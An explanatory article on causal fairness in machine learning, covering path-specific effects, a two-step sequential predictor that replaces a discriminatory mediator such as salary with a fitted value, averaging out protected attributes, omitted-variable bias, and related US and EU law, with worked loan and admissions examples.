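# Predicting a mediator first and the outcome second to block indirect discrimination

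## Protected attributes, mediators, and allowed and disallowed paths

Fair prediction is the branch of statistics and machine learning concerned with keeping predictors from passing on discrimination in the data they learn from. A *protected attribute* is a characteristic, such as sex, race or age, that should not influence a prediction, or should not influence it by certain routes. The routes matter because a protected attribute that is absent from the prediction formula can still affect the prediction by changing another variable that the formula uses.

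A lender that wants to predict how well applicants will repay their loans can use their previous salaries, since people who earn more find repayment easier. But if employers have paid women less than men for the same work, a woman will apply with a lower salary than an equally skilled man. The model then predicts worse repayment for her, and the lender charges her more. The lender has carried over the employers' discrimination, even though nobody there treated her differently for being a woman. Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, discuss a similar case, with race in place of sex, and argue that the lender should correct the salary before using it. The case is hard because the salary figure is accurate. Low pay, whatever its cause, makes a loan harder to repay, so a lender that doesn't use the discriminatory part of the salary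 loses some predictive accuracy.

### Causal diagrams and path-specific effects

Separating the discriminatory part of a salary from the rest requires some account of where salaries come from. The usual tool is the *structural causal model*, which the field takes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It is a set of equations, one per variable, each giving that variable as a function of its direct causes and of background noise, meaning everything the model leaves out. For the loan, let A be sex (1 for a woman, 0 for a man), Z years of relevant experience, W previous salary in thousands of dollars, and Y a repayment score. With invented numbers, the equations might be

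W = 20 + 3Z − 6A + noise

Y = 0.5W + Z + noise

where the two noise terms average zero and are independent of each other and of A and Z. The equals sign works as an assignment. Changing A changes W, and the new W then changes Y, but changing W by hand (through a raise, say) does nothing to A.

A *causal diagram* shows the same model without the numbers. It has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, here A → W, Z → W, W → Y and Z → Y. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) explains that the assumptions lie in the arrows the diagram omits. A missing arrow rules out a direct influence, whereas an arrow allows for one that may turn out to be zero. The loan diagram has no arrow from A to Y, which amounts to assuming that men and women with the same salary and experience repay equally well on average.

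A directed path is a chain of arrows that all point the same way. The arrow A → Y, where it exists, is the direct path from the protected attribute to the outcome. The path A → W → Y is indirect, and W, the variable in the middle, is a *mediator*.

The *path-specific effect* of a path is the change in the outcome when a change in A acts only along that path. In the loan model, switching A from 0 to 1 in the salary equation lowers the salary by 6, which lowers the repayment score by 3 points. If the equation for Y also contained a term −A, the total difference between a man and a comparable woman would be 4 points, but the effect along the salary path would still be 3.

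This quantity is strange outside invented equations, because it describes a man who draws the salary he would have drawn as a woman but remains a man in every other respect, and no such person exists. *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2018) gives a more concrete example. Smoking exposes people to smoke and nicotine. Suppose that smoke affects health through lung cancer, the mediator, and that nicotine affects it by other routes. A nonsmoker who wears a nicotine patch then receives the effect of nicotine without the effect of smoke. Sex and race have no comparable intervention, so estimates of their path-specific effects depend on a causal model and its assumptions.

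The classic dataset in this literature comes from graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s. Men who applied were more likely to be admitted than women, by 14 percentage points in the figures that Plečko and Bareinboim use. They give a simplified model with two departments that reproduces the gap. Women apply to the sciences with probability 0.5 and men with probability 0.7. The sciences admit 80% of applicants and the arts 10%, regardless of sex. Men are therefore admitted at a rate of 59% and women at 45%. The whole gap is due to the path from sex to choice of department to admission, and sex has no direct effect on admission. The gap would be the same if men and women chose departments alike and the admissions office favoured men by 14 points, so the effects along each path must be separated to tell the two cases apart.

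### Which paths to allow

Researchers can use a causal model to determine how much influence each path carries, but not which paths are objectionable. Nabi and Shpitser propose treating discrimination as the presence of an effect along certain "disallowed" paths, and they leave the choice of those paths to people who know the domain.

Nabi and Shpitser's main example is a construction firm that hires labourers. Sex should not influence the decision directly, but it also influences how many children an applicant has and how well the applicant does on a test of physical strength, both of which the firm could consider. Nabi and Shpitser disallow the path through children because they think women's careers should not suffer for bearing children. They allow the path through the strength test because the job requires strength, even though men and women score differently on it. In the notation used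 here, the number of children is W, a mediator on a disallowed path. The strength test belongs to Z, the *permitted inputs*, which the predictor may use without adjustment. The protected attribute may influence a permitted input as long as there is a good enough reason to use that input, and the reason depends on the job. Nabi and Shpitser note that a fitness test is appropriate for hiring construction workers but not accountants.

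Lawyers call such a reason *business necessity*. Plečko and Bareinboim connect it to two doctrines in US and EU discrimination cases. Disparate treatment is the use of the protected attribute itself, which corresponds to the direct path. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking practice puts one group at a disadvantage, which involves the indirect paths. Business necessity is the defence that exempts some of these indirect paths. Grabowicz, Perello and Takatsu (2019), in *Learning from Discriminatory Training Data*, cite Ricci v. DeStefano, in which the US Supreme Court accepted a promotion exam as consistent with business necessity although its results were associated with race.

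The computer-science counterpart is the *resolving variable*, which Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) define in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* as a variable that the protected attribute A influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. A prediction shows "unresolved discrimination" if a directed path runs from A to the prediction without passing through a resolving variable. Their example is department choice in Berkeley admissions. After adjusting for it, women had a slightly higher acceptance rate than men. Kilbertus and colleagues call this the sceptic's viewpoint, because every path is suspect until a resolving variable justifies it. Under a benevolent viewpoint, all paths are allowed except those through designated variables, such as an applicant's name.

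Labelling variables is less work than labelling paths, but it is also coarser. In Nabi and Shpitser's diagram, the number of children also influences the strength test, so another path runs from sex through children and strength to the hiring decision. Anyone who labels the test a resolving variable accepts that path too, and so can't separately consider whether the firm should count strength lost to childbearing, as they could if they judged each path.

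Reasonable people sometimes disagree about whether a path should be allowed. In *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness*, Chiappa and Isaac (2019) describe circumstances in which the department path at Berkeley would be unfair, though the other authors treat it as the standard example of an allowed path. Society may have discouraged women from applying to certain departments, or the college may have lowered admission rates in the departments that women tend to choose. In the second case, the unfairness lies in the arrow from department to admission.

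The law on indirect discrimination is in dispute in the United States. Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, reported in August that the Federal Trade Commission had stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, in line with other federal agencies. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reported that two organisations sued the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in October for eliminating or narrowing three protections in the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A lender therefore cannot rely on current federal enforcement alone to decide which paths to allow, and the statistical methods take that decision as given.

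### Dropping the attribute, or demanding independence from it

Leaving A out of the inputs, a policy known as fairness through unawareness, changes nothing in the loan model. The equation for Y contains no A, so the best prediction from sex, salary and experience is already 0.5W + Z, and a woman still scores 3 points lower on average than a man with the same experience. Where the data do contain a direct effect, dropping A removes the explicit use of sex but leaves the path through the mediator open. It can also shift weight onto proxies, which are variables that carry information about A and can stand in for it.

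A stricter demand is *statistical parity*, also called demographic parity, which requires the prediction to be statistically independent of the protected attribute. For a yes-or-no decision, men and women must receive a yes at the same rate. Parity would prevent the salary path from producing an overall gap. But it ignores how a difference arises, so it also rules out differences from allowed paths. A construction firm that scored every applicant on strength alone would fail it. Berkeley in the two-department model would also fail it, by 14 points, although each department treats men and women identically.

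Edström, Barros and colleagues (2026) make the same complaint in *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning*, using the example of COMPAS, a tool American courts use to assess the risk that a defendant will reoffend. If race and age are protected, and the number of prior offences is a business necessity that depends on both, then a score cannot be independent of race and age without excluding prior offences. Chiappa and Isaac say that parity is suitable when every path from the attribute to the outcome is unfair.

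Statistical parity also forbids differences that involve no causal path from A. Race and postcode may share historical causes without one influencing the other today, and a predictor that uses postcode will then differ by race on average. Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, split the gap between two groups' predictions into direct, indirect and spurious parts. The spurious part comes from shared causes like these. Parity can also be too lenient, because it requires only that the whole gap be zero, and parts of opposite sign can cancel. A predictor could therefore satisfy parity while penalising women along one path and favouring them along another.

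Nabi and Shpitser invented an example in which a spurious association hides nearly all the discrimination. The protected attribute is a past conviction, which 99% of the men and 1% of the women in the dataset have. Employers hire 6% of men with a conviction and 20% of men without one; for women the figures are 1% and 5%. A conviction greatly reduces both sexes' chances, yet the overall hiring rates are about 6% for people with a conviction and 5% for people without one. This is because the first group is almost all men, whom these employers prefer, and the second is almost all women. If convictions were assigned at random, the rates would be 3.5% and 12.5%. A test based on the raw rates would miss the discrimination and show a slight advantage for people with convictions.

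The lender needs something between these two remedies. Plečko and Bareinboim describe the options by marking each path as a business necessity or not. Marking no paths gives statistical parity, and marking all of them gives *predictive parity*, under which the protected attribute adds no information about the outcome once the prediction is known. An ordinary accurate model that uses all the variables meets that second standard. When only some paths are marked, the unmarked ones must carry no effect. Plečko and Bareinboim add that a marked path should carry the same effect in the prediction as it does in the world, a requirement that earlier work on path-specific fairness had left out. For the loan, this means closing A → W → Y while keeping the effect of experience, both direct and through salary. Discarding salary would also close the path, so a central question about the method is how much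 it can improve on that.

Sequential prediction is one proposed way to block the path. The lender first predicts each applicant's salary from permitted inputs, with the contribution of sex removed, and then uses this predicted salary instead of the real one to predict repayment. Edström and colleagues call this "fair sequential prediction". Grabowicz and colleagues had published a nested version in 2022 and returned to it in the 2023 conference version of *Learning from Discriminatory Training Data*.

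## The two-step prediction procedure and a worked example

A lender that wants to predict repayment sequentially needs records of past borrowers that include their sex, because it has to measure an influence before it can remove it. It must also have decided that the path from sex through salary is disallowed and that experience is a permitted input. It then builds two models, one of the mediator and one of the outcome:

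1. Fit a model of the mediator W on the permitted inputs Z and the protected attribute A.
2. Remove A's contribution from that model. This leaves a formula for the *fitted mediator*, written Ŵ, that depends only on Z.
3. Fit a model of the outcome Y on A, the observed W and Z.
4. Remove A's direct contribution from the outcome model.
5. For a new person, calculate Ŵ from Z and enter it in the outcome model in place of the observed W. The result is the prediction, Ŷ.

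A predictor built this way is called a *sequential predictor*. The two fits are ordinary regressions, so the lender can use least squares, a neural network or any other method that predicts well. Neither fit depends on the other, so the lender can do them in either order.

The lender puts sex into the salary model before taking it out again so that the regression doesn't attribute part of the pay gap to experience. It would do so if sex were left out from the start, because the women in the data have less experience.

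### Removing the attribute's contribution

In a linear model, the lender can remove A's contribution by fixing A at the same value for everyone. The usual choice is A's mean, which for a 0/1 attribute is the share of people in group 1.

Other models need a more general method, *averaging out the protected attribute*. The lender runs the fitted model on each applicant twice, once as if the applicant were a man and once as if the applicant were a woman. It then averages the two results, weighting them for every applicant by the shares of men and women in the data. Because neither run uses the applicant's actual sex, it can affect the average only through the other inputs. For a linear model, this gives the same answer as setting A to its mean.

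Grabowicz and colleagues introduced this step in a 2022 paper and call the averaged model a "marginal interventional mixture". They wanted to remove the protected attribute without changing how the model uses everything else. They prove that averaging over the attribute's own distribution achieves this in one specific sense. When another input changes, the averaged model's prediction changes by the same amount as the full model's prediction does on average over the protected attribute.

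### The salary example

Give the loan model slightly different numbers and a direct effect of sex. Half the applicants are men (A = 0) and half are women (A = 1). The men have 10 years of relevant experience on average and the women 8, with a variance of 4 within each group. Previous salary, in thousands of dollars, and the repayment score follow the equations

W = 30 + 2Z − 6A + noise

Y = 10 + 0.5W + Z − 2A + noise

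The noise terms are as before, and the one for salaries has a standard deviation of 4. Employers pay an extra $2,000 for each year of experience, and they pay women $6,000 less than equally experienced men. Women also score 2 points lower than men with the same salary and experience, perhaps because the loan officers who compiled the scores marked them down. The lender disallows both this direct path and the one through salary. It permits experience as an input, including the two-year difference between men and women.

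With enough data, the lender's regressions recover both equations. Setting A to its mean of 0.5 in the salary equation gives the fitted salary:

Ŵ = 30 + 2Z − 3 = 27 + 2Z

The same substitution in the other equation turns it into 9 + 0.5W + Z. The lender then puts the fitted salary in place of W:

Ŷ = 9 + 0.5(27 + 2Z) + Z = 22.5 + 2Z

Suppose a woman has 12 years of experience and a salary of 52, compared with an average of 48 for women with her experience. The unconstrained model, which uses all three variables as observed, predicts 10 + 26 + 12 − 2 = 46. Her fitted salary is 51, and the sequential prediction is 46.5. This is half a point higher than the unconstrained prediction because averaging out her sex in the outcome model adds 1 point, while replacing her salary of 52 with 51 subtracts half a point.

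The effect is easier to see by comparison with a man who has the same 12 years of experience and also earns 4 more than is typical for his group, so his salary is 58.

| | Woman | Man | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed salary | 52 | 58 | 6 |
| Fitted salary | 51 | 51 | 0 |
| Unconstrained prediction | 46 | 51 | 5 |
| Prediction with only the direct effect removed | 47 | 50 | 3 |
| Sequential prediction | 46.5 | 46.5 | 0 |

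The gap of 5 points consists of 2 points of direct effect and 3 points that come through salary. The sequential prediction removes both, raising the woman's prediction by half a point and lowering the man's by 4.5. The changes are unequal because both earn 4 more than the salary equation predicts for someone of their sex and experience. The fitted salary leaves out this excess, which lowers each prediction by 2 points. Chiappa's *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018) avoids this loss with a *corrected mediator*, which keeps the person's own deviation and removes only the part of the salary due to A.

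In the data, men score 45 on average and women 36. Of that 9-point gap, 2 points are the direct effect and 3 come from unequal pay for equal experience. The other 4 come from the two-year difference in experience, since each year adds 1 point directly and 1 through salary. The sequential predictions average 42.5 for men and 38.5 for women, so a gap of 4 points remains. The procedure therefore doesn't produce statistical parity, and it shouldn't, because the lender has permitted the use of experience.

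The sequential predictions have the same average over all applicants as the data, 40.5. The match depends on the value at which the lender fixes A. If the lender treated everyone as a man, by setting A to 0 in both equations, the prediction would be 25 + 2Z, and every applicant would score 2.5 points higher. The increase would not matter to a lender that only ranks applicants, but it would matter to one that applies a fixed cut-off or converts the score into an interest rate.

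Grabowicz and colleagues criticise Chiappa's method for relying on a reference value, which is zero in the example they discuss. They find the choice arbitrary, and it is unclear what the reference should be for an attribute with many values, such as age. Using a reference value also reduces accuracy. In a linear model, the mean squared error rises by the square of the shift, which would be 6.25 here. Treating everyone as a man makes sense, though, if one thinks employers underpaid women and paid men correctly. Using the mean as the reference implies that the correct salary lies halfway between men's and women's.

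### Training on observed salaries and predicting from fitted ones

The outcome model learns from observed salaries, but the lender applies it to fitted ones. This looks like a mistake because a model should normally get the same kind of input in training and in use.

The model has to learn how much salary affects repayment, and past borrowers repaid their loans out of their actual salaries. Among women with 12 years of experience, some earned 44 and others 52, and the regression estimates the coefficient of 0.5 from such comparisons. Fitted salaries would not allow this, because everyone with 12 years of experience has the same fitted salary. In the example, Ŵ is exactly 27 + 2Z, so a regression of Y on Ŵ and Z could not separate the effect of salary from the effect of experience. The formulas 0.5Ŵ + Z and Ŵ differ only by a constant and would fit the data equally well.

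Observed salaries carry the pay gap into the predictions. If the lender enters them in the formula 9 + 0.5W + Z, the woman in the table gets 47 and the man gets 50.

The influence along a path is the product of the influences along its arrows. For A → W → Y this is −6 × 0.5 = −3. Setting either factor to zero blocks the path. The lender could set the second factor to zero by making the outcome model ignore salary, or set the first to zero by generating a salary that doesn't depend on sex. With the generated salary, the second factor can keep its true value of 0.5. Edström and colleagues describe both options, using derivatives instead of coefficients so that the argument also covers curved relationships.

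Their instructions for working from data follow the same logic. They build each model by "fair tuning", which means first training an ordinary neural network and then adjusting it. The adjustment penalises any response to inputs on disallowed paths and any change in the response to inputs on allowed ones. When they fit the outcome model, they mark the arrow from W to Y as allowed, even though the longer path from A through W to Y is not, because the mediator model has already dealt with the objectionable arrow from A to W and the outcome model should represent the effect of salary faithfully.

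Researchers outside fairness also train models on observed mediators and use predicted mediators for new cases. *High-dimensional Many-to-many-to-many Mediation Analysis* (2026) presents a method for settings such as genetics, where the mediators might be brain scans. Researchers estimate the model from people for whom they have genetic data, scans and outcomes. For a new person, they predict the scan measurements from the genetic data, then predict the outcomes from those predictions and the genetic data, which saves the cost of a scan. These researchers want to keep the influence of the genes, whereas the lender removes the influence of sex at both stages.

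Once the lender has fitted the models, it likewise needs to know only a new applicant's experience, and can stop asking about sex and salary. It still needs both variables in the training data, and would need them again to refit the models.

Mixing observed and fitted values carries a risk, because the outcome model must make sensible predictions for combinations of inputs that may be rare in the data. This causes no trouble in the example. People with 12 years of experience have a fitted salary of $51,000, and the typical observed salaries are $48,000 for women and $54,000 for men, so many people of both sexes earn about $51,000. If employers had paid women $30,000 less than men, the fitted salary would be $15,000 from the typical salary of either sex, almost four standard deviations away, and the data would include hardly anyone like that. A linear model could still predict well there if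 the true relationship were linear, but a neural network's prediction would depend more on its architecture than on the data.

### More than one mediator

Salary affects other things a lender might look at. Suppose the lender also uses savings, and that each extra $1,000 of salary adds $400 to them. Women then have $2,400 less in savings, on average, than men with the same experience. If the lender replaced salary with its fitted value but still used observed savings, the pay gap would still affect its predictions through savings.

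Edström and colleagues therefore require that any variable downstream of a generated variable also be generated, using the generated version of its parent. The lender first calculates the fitted salary, then predicts savings from it, and uses both figures to predict repayment. With a longer chain, the lender continues in the same way, following the arrows.

Grabowicz and colleagues work through a linear model with two mediators, the first of which influences the second. They assume that the protected attribute's influence on the first is unfair and that its direct influence on the second is fair. To predict the second mediator, they use the fitted value of the first but the person's actual protected attribute. The savings model would likewise use the applicant's actual sex if the lender considered a direct difference between men's and women's saving habits acceptable. In that case the lender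 would need to know each new applicant's sex after all.

### Origins

The concern behind this procedure predates the literature on fair machine learning. In the 1980s, American universities used regression to check whether they paid women fairly. They predicted each academic's salary from qualifications and position, then looked at whether women tended to earn less than predicted. Johnson, Riggs and Downey (1987) point out that the results are only as good as the variables in the equation, which may themselves be "contaminated with bias". If a university is slow to promote women, controlling for rank will hide part of the pay gap that the regression is meant to detect. Johnson and colleagues were writing about audits of existing salaries, though, not fair predictors for new cases.

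*Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, a 2022 paper by Grabowicz and colleagues, describes the two-step procedure. Most of the paper is about removing direct discrimination by averaging out the protected attribute. A short section covers inputs that the attribute has influenced unfairly. A bank can either leave out such an input or apply the averaging method twice, first to a model of the input and then to the model of the outcome. Grabowicz and colleagues call the second option "nested use".

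They illustrate it with a loan applicant's interest rate. Let A stand for race, coded as positive for White applicants and negative for others, and let Z be job-related skill. Salary is W = Z + A, so employers pay White applicants more for the same skill. The interest rate is Y = b − W − A, where b is a fixed base rate, so White applicants also get a lower rate at the same salary. If Ā is the mean of A, averaging it out of the salary equation gives Ŵ = Z + Ā. Putting this into the rate equation, with A averaged out there too, gives

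Ŷ = b − (Z + Ā) − Ā = b − Z − 2Ā

The last term is the same for everyone, so the rate varies only with skill. The example shows the algebra clearly, but it avoids the main practical difficulty by assuming that salary has no noise and that the bank can observe skill.

*Learning from Discriminatory Training Data*, by Grabowicz and colleagues, proposes judging a fair learning method by whether it performs well on fair test data after training on discriminatory data. This makes fairness a problem of "dataset shift", a difference between the data a model learns from and the data it is used on. In the loan example, the training data come from a world in which employers underpay women, and the target is a world in which they don't. A given salary would help with repayment just as much in that world, so the lender can keep the coefficient it learned from real salaries. The way employers set salaries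 would change, and the fitted mediator replaces that part.

The name "fair sequential prediction" comes from an appendix to the 2026 paper by Edström and colleagues. They place the method in a wider family of predictors that generate variables in sequence along a causal diagram, including one for adapting data and another for producing fair synthetic data. Their main contribution is a set of criteria for determining which paths a predictor has closed and which it has preserved, and they show algebraically in the appendix that a sequential predictor can meet these criteria. They don't test the sequential version on data, because their simulations and COMPAS study cover only direct paths from the protected attribute.

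### When to use it

Edström and colleagues recommend sequential prediction in two situations. One is when a variable on a disallowed path predicts the outcome well but is not a business necessity, like salary in the loan example. Among applicants of the same sex, salaries have a standard deviation of about 5.7, and a difference of that size changes the score by almost 3 points. A lender would be reluctant to discard that much information but can't justify using salary as it stands.

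The other situation arises when the outcome model fails a condition that the mediator model satisfies. Roughly, the condition is that the influence to be removed must not interact with the influence to be kept. The appendix has an example in which the equations are

W = aA + bZ + noise

Y = cA + dWZ + noise

where a, b, c and d are fixed numbers. Salary and experience now enter the outcome as a product, so a higher salary helps an experienced applicant more than an inexperienced one. A lender that tries to close the salary path within the outcome model has to make the prediction insensitive to W. But part of what experience does in this equation is to determine how much salary counts, so the lender can't remove one and leave the other as it was.

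The salary equation doesn't have this problem, because it adds the A and Z terms. The lender can delete aA and keep bZ, which gives Ŵ = bZ and then Ŷ = dŴZ. (A has a mean of zero in this example, so deleting aA is the same as setting A to its mean.) The outcome model keeps the product ŴZ, and sex no longer affects either factor.

### The need for a permitted predictor of the mediator

Edström and colleagues state that a limitation of the procedure is that it needs a permitted variable on which to regress the mediator. If employers took no account of experience, the salary equation might be W = 50 − 6A + noise. After the lender averages out A, everyone's fitted salary is 47, and the prediction becomes 9 + 23.5 + Z. Salary adds 23.5 points to every applicant's score, so the lender learns no more from salary than if it had dropped the variable.

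Most real cases lie somewhere between this and a perfect prediction of the mediator. In the main example, experience accounts for half the variance in salary among people of the same sex, and the noise for the other half. A lender might predict salary better by adding inputs such as training or hours worked, but each input has to be permitted as well as informative. Job title would probably predict salary better than experience does, but if employers steer women into lower-paid jobs, a salary predicted from job titles will reproduce part of the discrimination the lender set out to remove.

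In the interest-rate example, the permitted input is skill, which banks don't usually measure. Grabowicz and colleagues suggest that a bank could instead get a corrected salary from another source, such as the applicant's employer. They consider the employer better placed to calculate it and legally required to do so. The employer does know more about the applicant's work, but one that underpays women has little incentive to tell a bank by how much.

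## Why the protected attribute is needed in training

If a lender predicts salaries by regressing salary on experience alone, it needs no data about sex, but experience is partly a proxy for sex in the resulting formula.

### Omitted-variable bias in the salary model

Suppose the mediator follows the equation

W = α + βZ + γA + noise

where α, β and γ are fixed numbers and the noise is unrelated to Z and A. A least-squares regression of W on Z alone has the slope Cov(Z, W) / Var(Z). Substituting the equation for W gives

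Cov(Z, W) / Var(Z) = β + γδ, where δ = Cov(Z, A) / Var(Z)

The number δ is the slope from a regression of A on Z, so it measures how quickly the mix of applicants changes with experience. Statisticians call the extra term γδ *omitted-variable bias*. It is zero if A has no effect on W, or if A and Z are uncorrelated.

Neither is true in the salary example, where W = 30 + 2Z − 6A + noise. Half the applicants are women, and they average 8 years of experience against the men's 10, so the covariance of experience and sex is 0.5 × 0.5 × (8 − 10) = −0.5. The variance of experience is 5, made up of 4 within each group and 1 from the difference between the groups. That makes δ = −0.5/5 = −0.1, meaning that the share of women falls by about 10 percentage points with each extra year. The slope on experience is then

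2 + (−6)(−0.1) = 2.6

and the fitted salary is 21.6 + 2.6Z instead of 27 + 2Z. Employers pay $2,000 for a year of experience, but the regression credits it with $2,600, and the additional $600 comes from the pay gap between men and women. Average fitted salaries now differ between the groups by 2 × 2.6 = 5.2 thousand dollars. The lender has accepted a difference of 4, which reflects the men's two extra years at the true rate of pay. In the final predictions, the gap between men and women grows from 4 points to 4.6, or to 5 if the lender leaves sex out of the outcome model as well.

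The distortion depends on an applicant's experience but not on their sex. A man with 6 years of experience gets a fitted salary of 37.2 instead of 39 because most applicants with so little experience are women, even though no employer has underpaid him. A woman with 12 years gains 1.8 because most applicants with that much experience are men.

The lender meant to remove a $6,000 pay gap, but $1,200 of it, or 20%, has come back. Experience also explains 20% of the variance in sex among these applicants. In a linear regression with a 0/1 attribute, the two percentages are always equal, however many permitted inputs there are. The shortcut therefore gets worse as the lender adds inputs that help predict sex. With enough of them to reveal almost everyone's sex, nearly the whole $6,000 would return, even if each input looked harmless on its own.

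Ordinary model checking would not catch the problem. The shortcut predicts observed salaries with a mean squared error of 23.2, compared with 25 for the correct formula. A lender that compared the two on past applicants would choose the shortcut, because guessing an applicant's sex helps predict a salary that depends on it.

The same thing happens when the attribute affects the outcome directly. Grabowicz and colleagues show this in a version of their interest-rate example that assumes salary is unrelated to race. Clerks set rates by the rule Y = b − Z₁ − A, where Z₁ is relative salary, and b and A are the base rate and race, as before. The data also include a zip code, Z₂, which the clerks ignored but which has a correlation of r with race. A regression that includes race recovers the clerks' rule. If the bank drops race first, and the variables are on the same scale, the regression gives

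Ŷ = b − Z₁ − rZ₂

Because the bank obeyed a rule against using race, applicants from poorer neighbourhoods now pay more. This is redlining, the old practice of refusing loans to districts where minorities lived.

In *Learning from Discriminatory Training Data*, Grabowicz and colleagues return to this example and measure each model's squared error against the rates that fair clerks would have set. With standardised variables, the error is 1 for the model that keeps race and r² for the model that drops it. Dropping race reduces the error, but it gives the fair rates only if the zip code carries no information about race. Averaging race out removes the error.

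Edström and colleagues saw a similar shift in neural networks. They simulated an outcome equal to the sum of two permitted inputs minus the protected attribute, plus noise. Both inputs were correlated with the attribute. When they only penalised the network for responding to the attribute, its response to each permitted input was on average about 0.5 below the true value of 1. This network predicted better than one that kept the correct responses, again as expected if the permitted inputs act as proxies for the attribute.

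### Averaging with fixed weights

The remedy changes only the weights in an average. Write m(z, a) for the mean salary of people with experience z and sex a. A flexible model of salary on experience alone estimates

E[W | Z = z] = Σₐ m(z, a) P(a | z)

where P(a | z) is the share of each sex among people with that much experience. Averaging out the protected attribute replaces those shares with a fixed distribution π:

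Ŵ(z) = Σₐ m(z, a) π(a)

If experience is normally distributed within each sex, about 18% of applicants with 12 years of experience are women. The first formula therefore weights the women's typical salary of 48 by 18% and the men's 54 by 82%, which gives 52.9. The second weights them equally and gives 51. Regressing on experience alone amounts to guessing each applicant's sex from experience, and the second formula's fixed weights prevent that guess from affecting the prediction.

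Economists proposed a linear version of this before the machine-learning literature took it up. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-Discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, considered models such as the ones that American states use to predict which unemployed workers will exhaust their benefits. They suggested estimating the model with every predictor, including those that society finds unacceptable, and then giving everyone the population mean of the unacceptable ones. For a single outcome this is

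Ŷ = α̂ + β̂Z + γ̂Ā

where Ā is the mean of A. The slope β̂ comes from a regression that includes A, so it contains no omitted-variable bias from that source.

Setting A to its mean gives the same result as averaging the predictions over A only if the model is linear in A. Suppose a logistic model predicts a 20% chance of default for an applicant as a woman and 60% as a man. The average is 40%, but setting A to one half gives 38%. A neural network trained only on zeros and ones might return almost anything at one half. Averaging the predictions avoids this problem because it uses only values of A that occur in the data.

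Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022) made the general form standard in actuarial work with *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing*. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) restates their three prices. The best-estimate price, μ(z, a), is the expected claim given everything the insurer knows. The unawareness price is the expected claim given the permitted inputs alone, and so depends implicitly on P(a | z). The discrimination-free price is

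Σₐ μ(z, a) P*(a)

where P* is a "pricing distribution" that the insurer chooses. Its natural choice is the attribute's distribution in the population, but the insurer can pick another, for instance to make total premiums match total expected claims. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) also allows for "another socially justified prior", and notes that the last two prices coincide when the attribute carries no information about claims beyond what the permitted inputs provide.

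That paper describes the price as free of both direct and indirect discrimination, which is true only if "indirect" means using other variables to infer the protected attribute. The price uses those variables as observed, so a lender that applied the formula only to the repayment score would still let the attribute affect the score through salary.

### Choosing the averaging distribution

In the salary example, changing π shifts everyone's fitted salary by the same amount, because the pay gap is $6,000 at every level of experience. The choice has further effects when the gap varies. Suppose instead that employers start men and women on the same pay but give women smaller rises, so that men earn 30 + 2Z on average and women 30 + 1.4Z. If π is now the weight on the women's equation, the fitted salary is

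Ŵ = 30 + (2 − 0.6π)Z

and the weight determines how much a year of experience is worth.

| Basis for the weight | Weight on women's equation | Fitted salary | Average fitted salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in the population | 0.50 | 30 + 1.70Z | 45.3 |
| Smallest squared error | 0.40 | 30 + 1.76Z | 45.9 |
| Correct overall average | 0.44 | 30 + 1.73Z | 45.6 |
| Everyone treated as a man | 0 | 30 + 2Z | 48.0 |

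The first row is the *marginal interventional mixture*. Grabowicz and colleagues show that it also preserves the influence of the other inputs under SHAP, a measure of how much each input contributes to a model's prediction. Its average prediction here is 0.3 below the true average salary of 45.6, because the men have more experience and also earn more for each year of it.

The second row is the *optimal interventional mixture* from Grabowicz and colleagues' 2023 paper. It keeps the fitted model m fixed and chooses

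π* = the distribution π that minimises E[loss(W, Σₐ m(Z, a) π(a))]

subject to the weights being non-negative and summing to 1. With squared error, this is a convex problem, so standard software finds the best weights reliably. In the table, the weights favour the men's equation because men have more experience on average, and a wrong slope causes the largest errors for experienced people.

Grabowicz and colleagues prove that this mixture recovers the fair relationship up to a constant if discrimination simply adds an amount h(A) to the fair value, the model is correctly specified and there is enough data. The constant is unknown because data from a discriminatory world can't show whether employers underpaid women, overpaid men or did some of both. Under the same assumptions, the marginal mixture does equally well for squared error.

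When the gap grows with experience, the proof no longer applies. The "optimal" weights are then those that best reproduce salaries that employers set unfairly, and it's unclear why a lender should want that. The third row has a practical justification, since an insurer whose premiums don't cover its claims will lose money. Choosing among the weights partly means judging what fair pay would have been, and the choice becomes harder the more the attribute interacts with the permitted inputs.

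In an extreme case, averaging over the protected attribute removes all the predictive information. Edström and colleagues simulated an outcome equal to the product of two variables and a protected attribute with mean zero. Replacing the attribute with its mean makes the product zero whatever the other two variables are, so their marginalised predictor did poorly. It did reasonably well in the linear simulation. They developed fair tuning partly to allow a compromise in cases like the product simulation.

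With several protected attributes, the method requires a distribution over their combinations. A lender that protects race and sex would run each applicant through the model once for every combination of the two and average the results. Grabowicz and colleagues present this as a way to deal with discrimination against groups such as young Black men. It requires reliable estimates for every combination, including some with few people in the data. A similar problem arises when few people in a protected group have a particular value of a permitted input. If hardly any women have more than 15 years of experience, for example, the model has to extrapolate to assign such a woman a salary.

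### European law on using protected data

The method needs A to fit the models but not to apply them, so a lender can use it only if the law lets the lender hold data on A. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts "special categories" of personal data, which include racial or ethnic origin, religion and health but not sex or age. A lender therefore needs only an ordinary legal basis to process data on sex, but for data on race it also needs one of the regulation's exceptions.

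Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act allowed providers of high-risk systems, a category that includes most credit scoring of individuals, to process special categories of data to correct bias. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaced that paragraph with a new Article 4a. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. Providers of high-risk systems may still process such data where this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. The new article extends the permission to companies that deploy these systems, such as a bank that buys its scoring model from someone else, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models.

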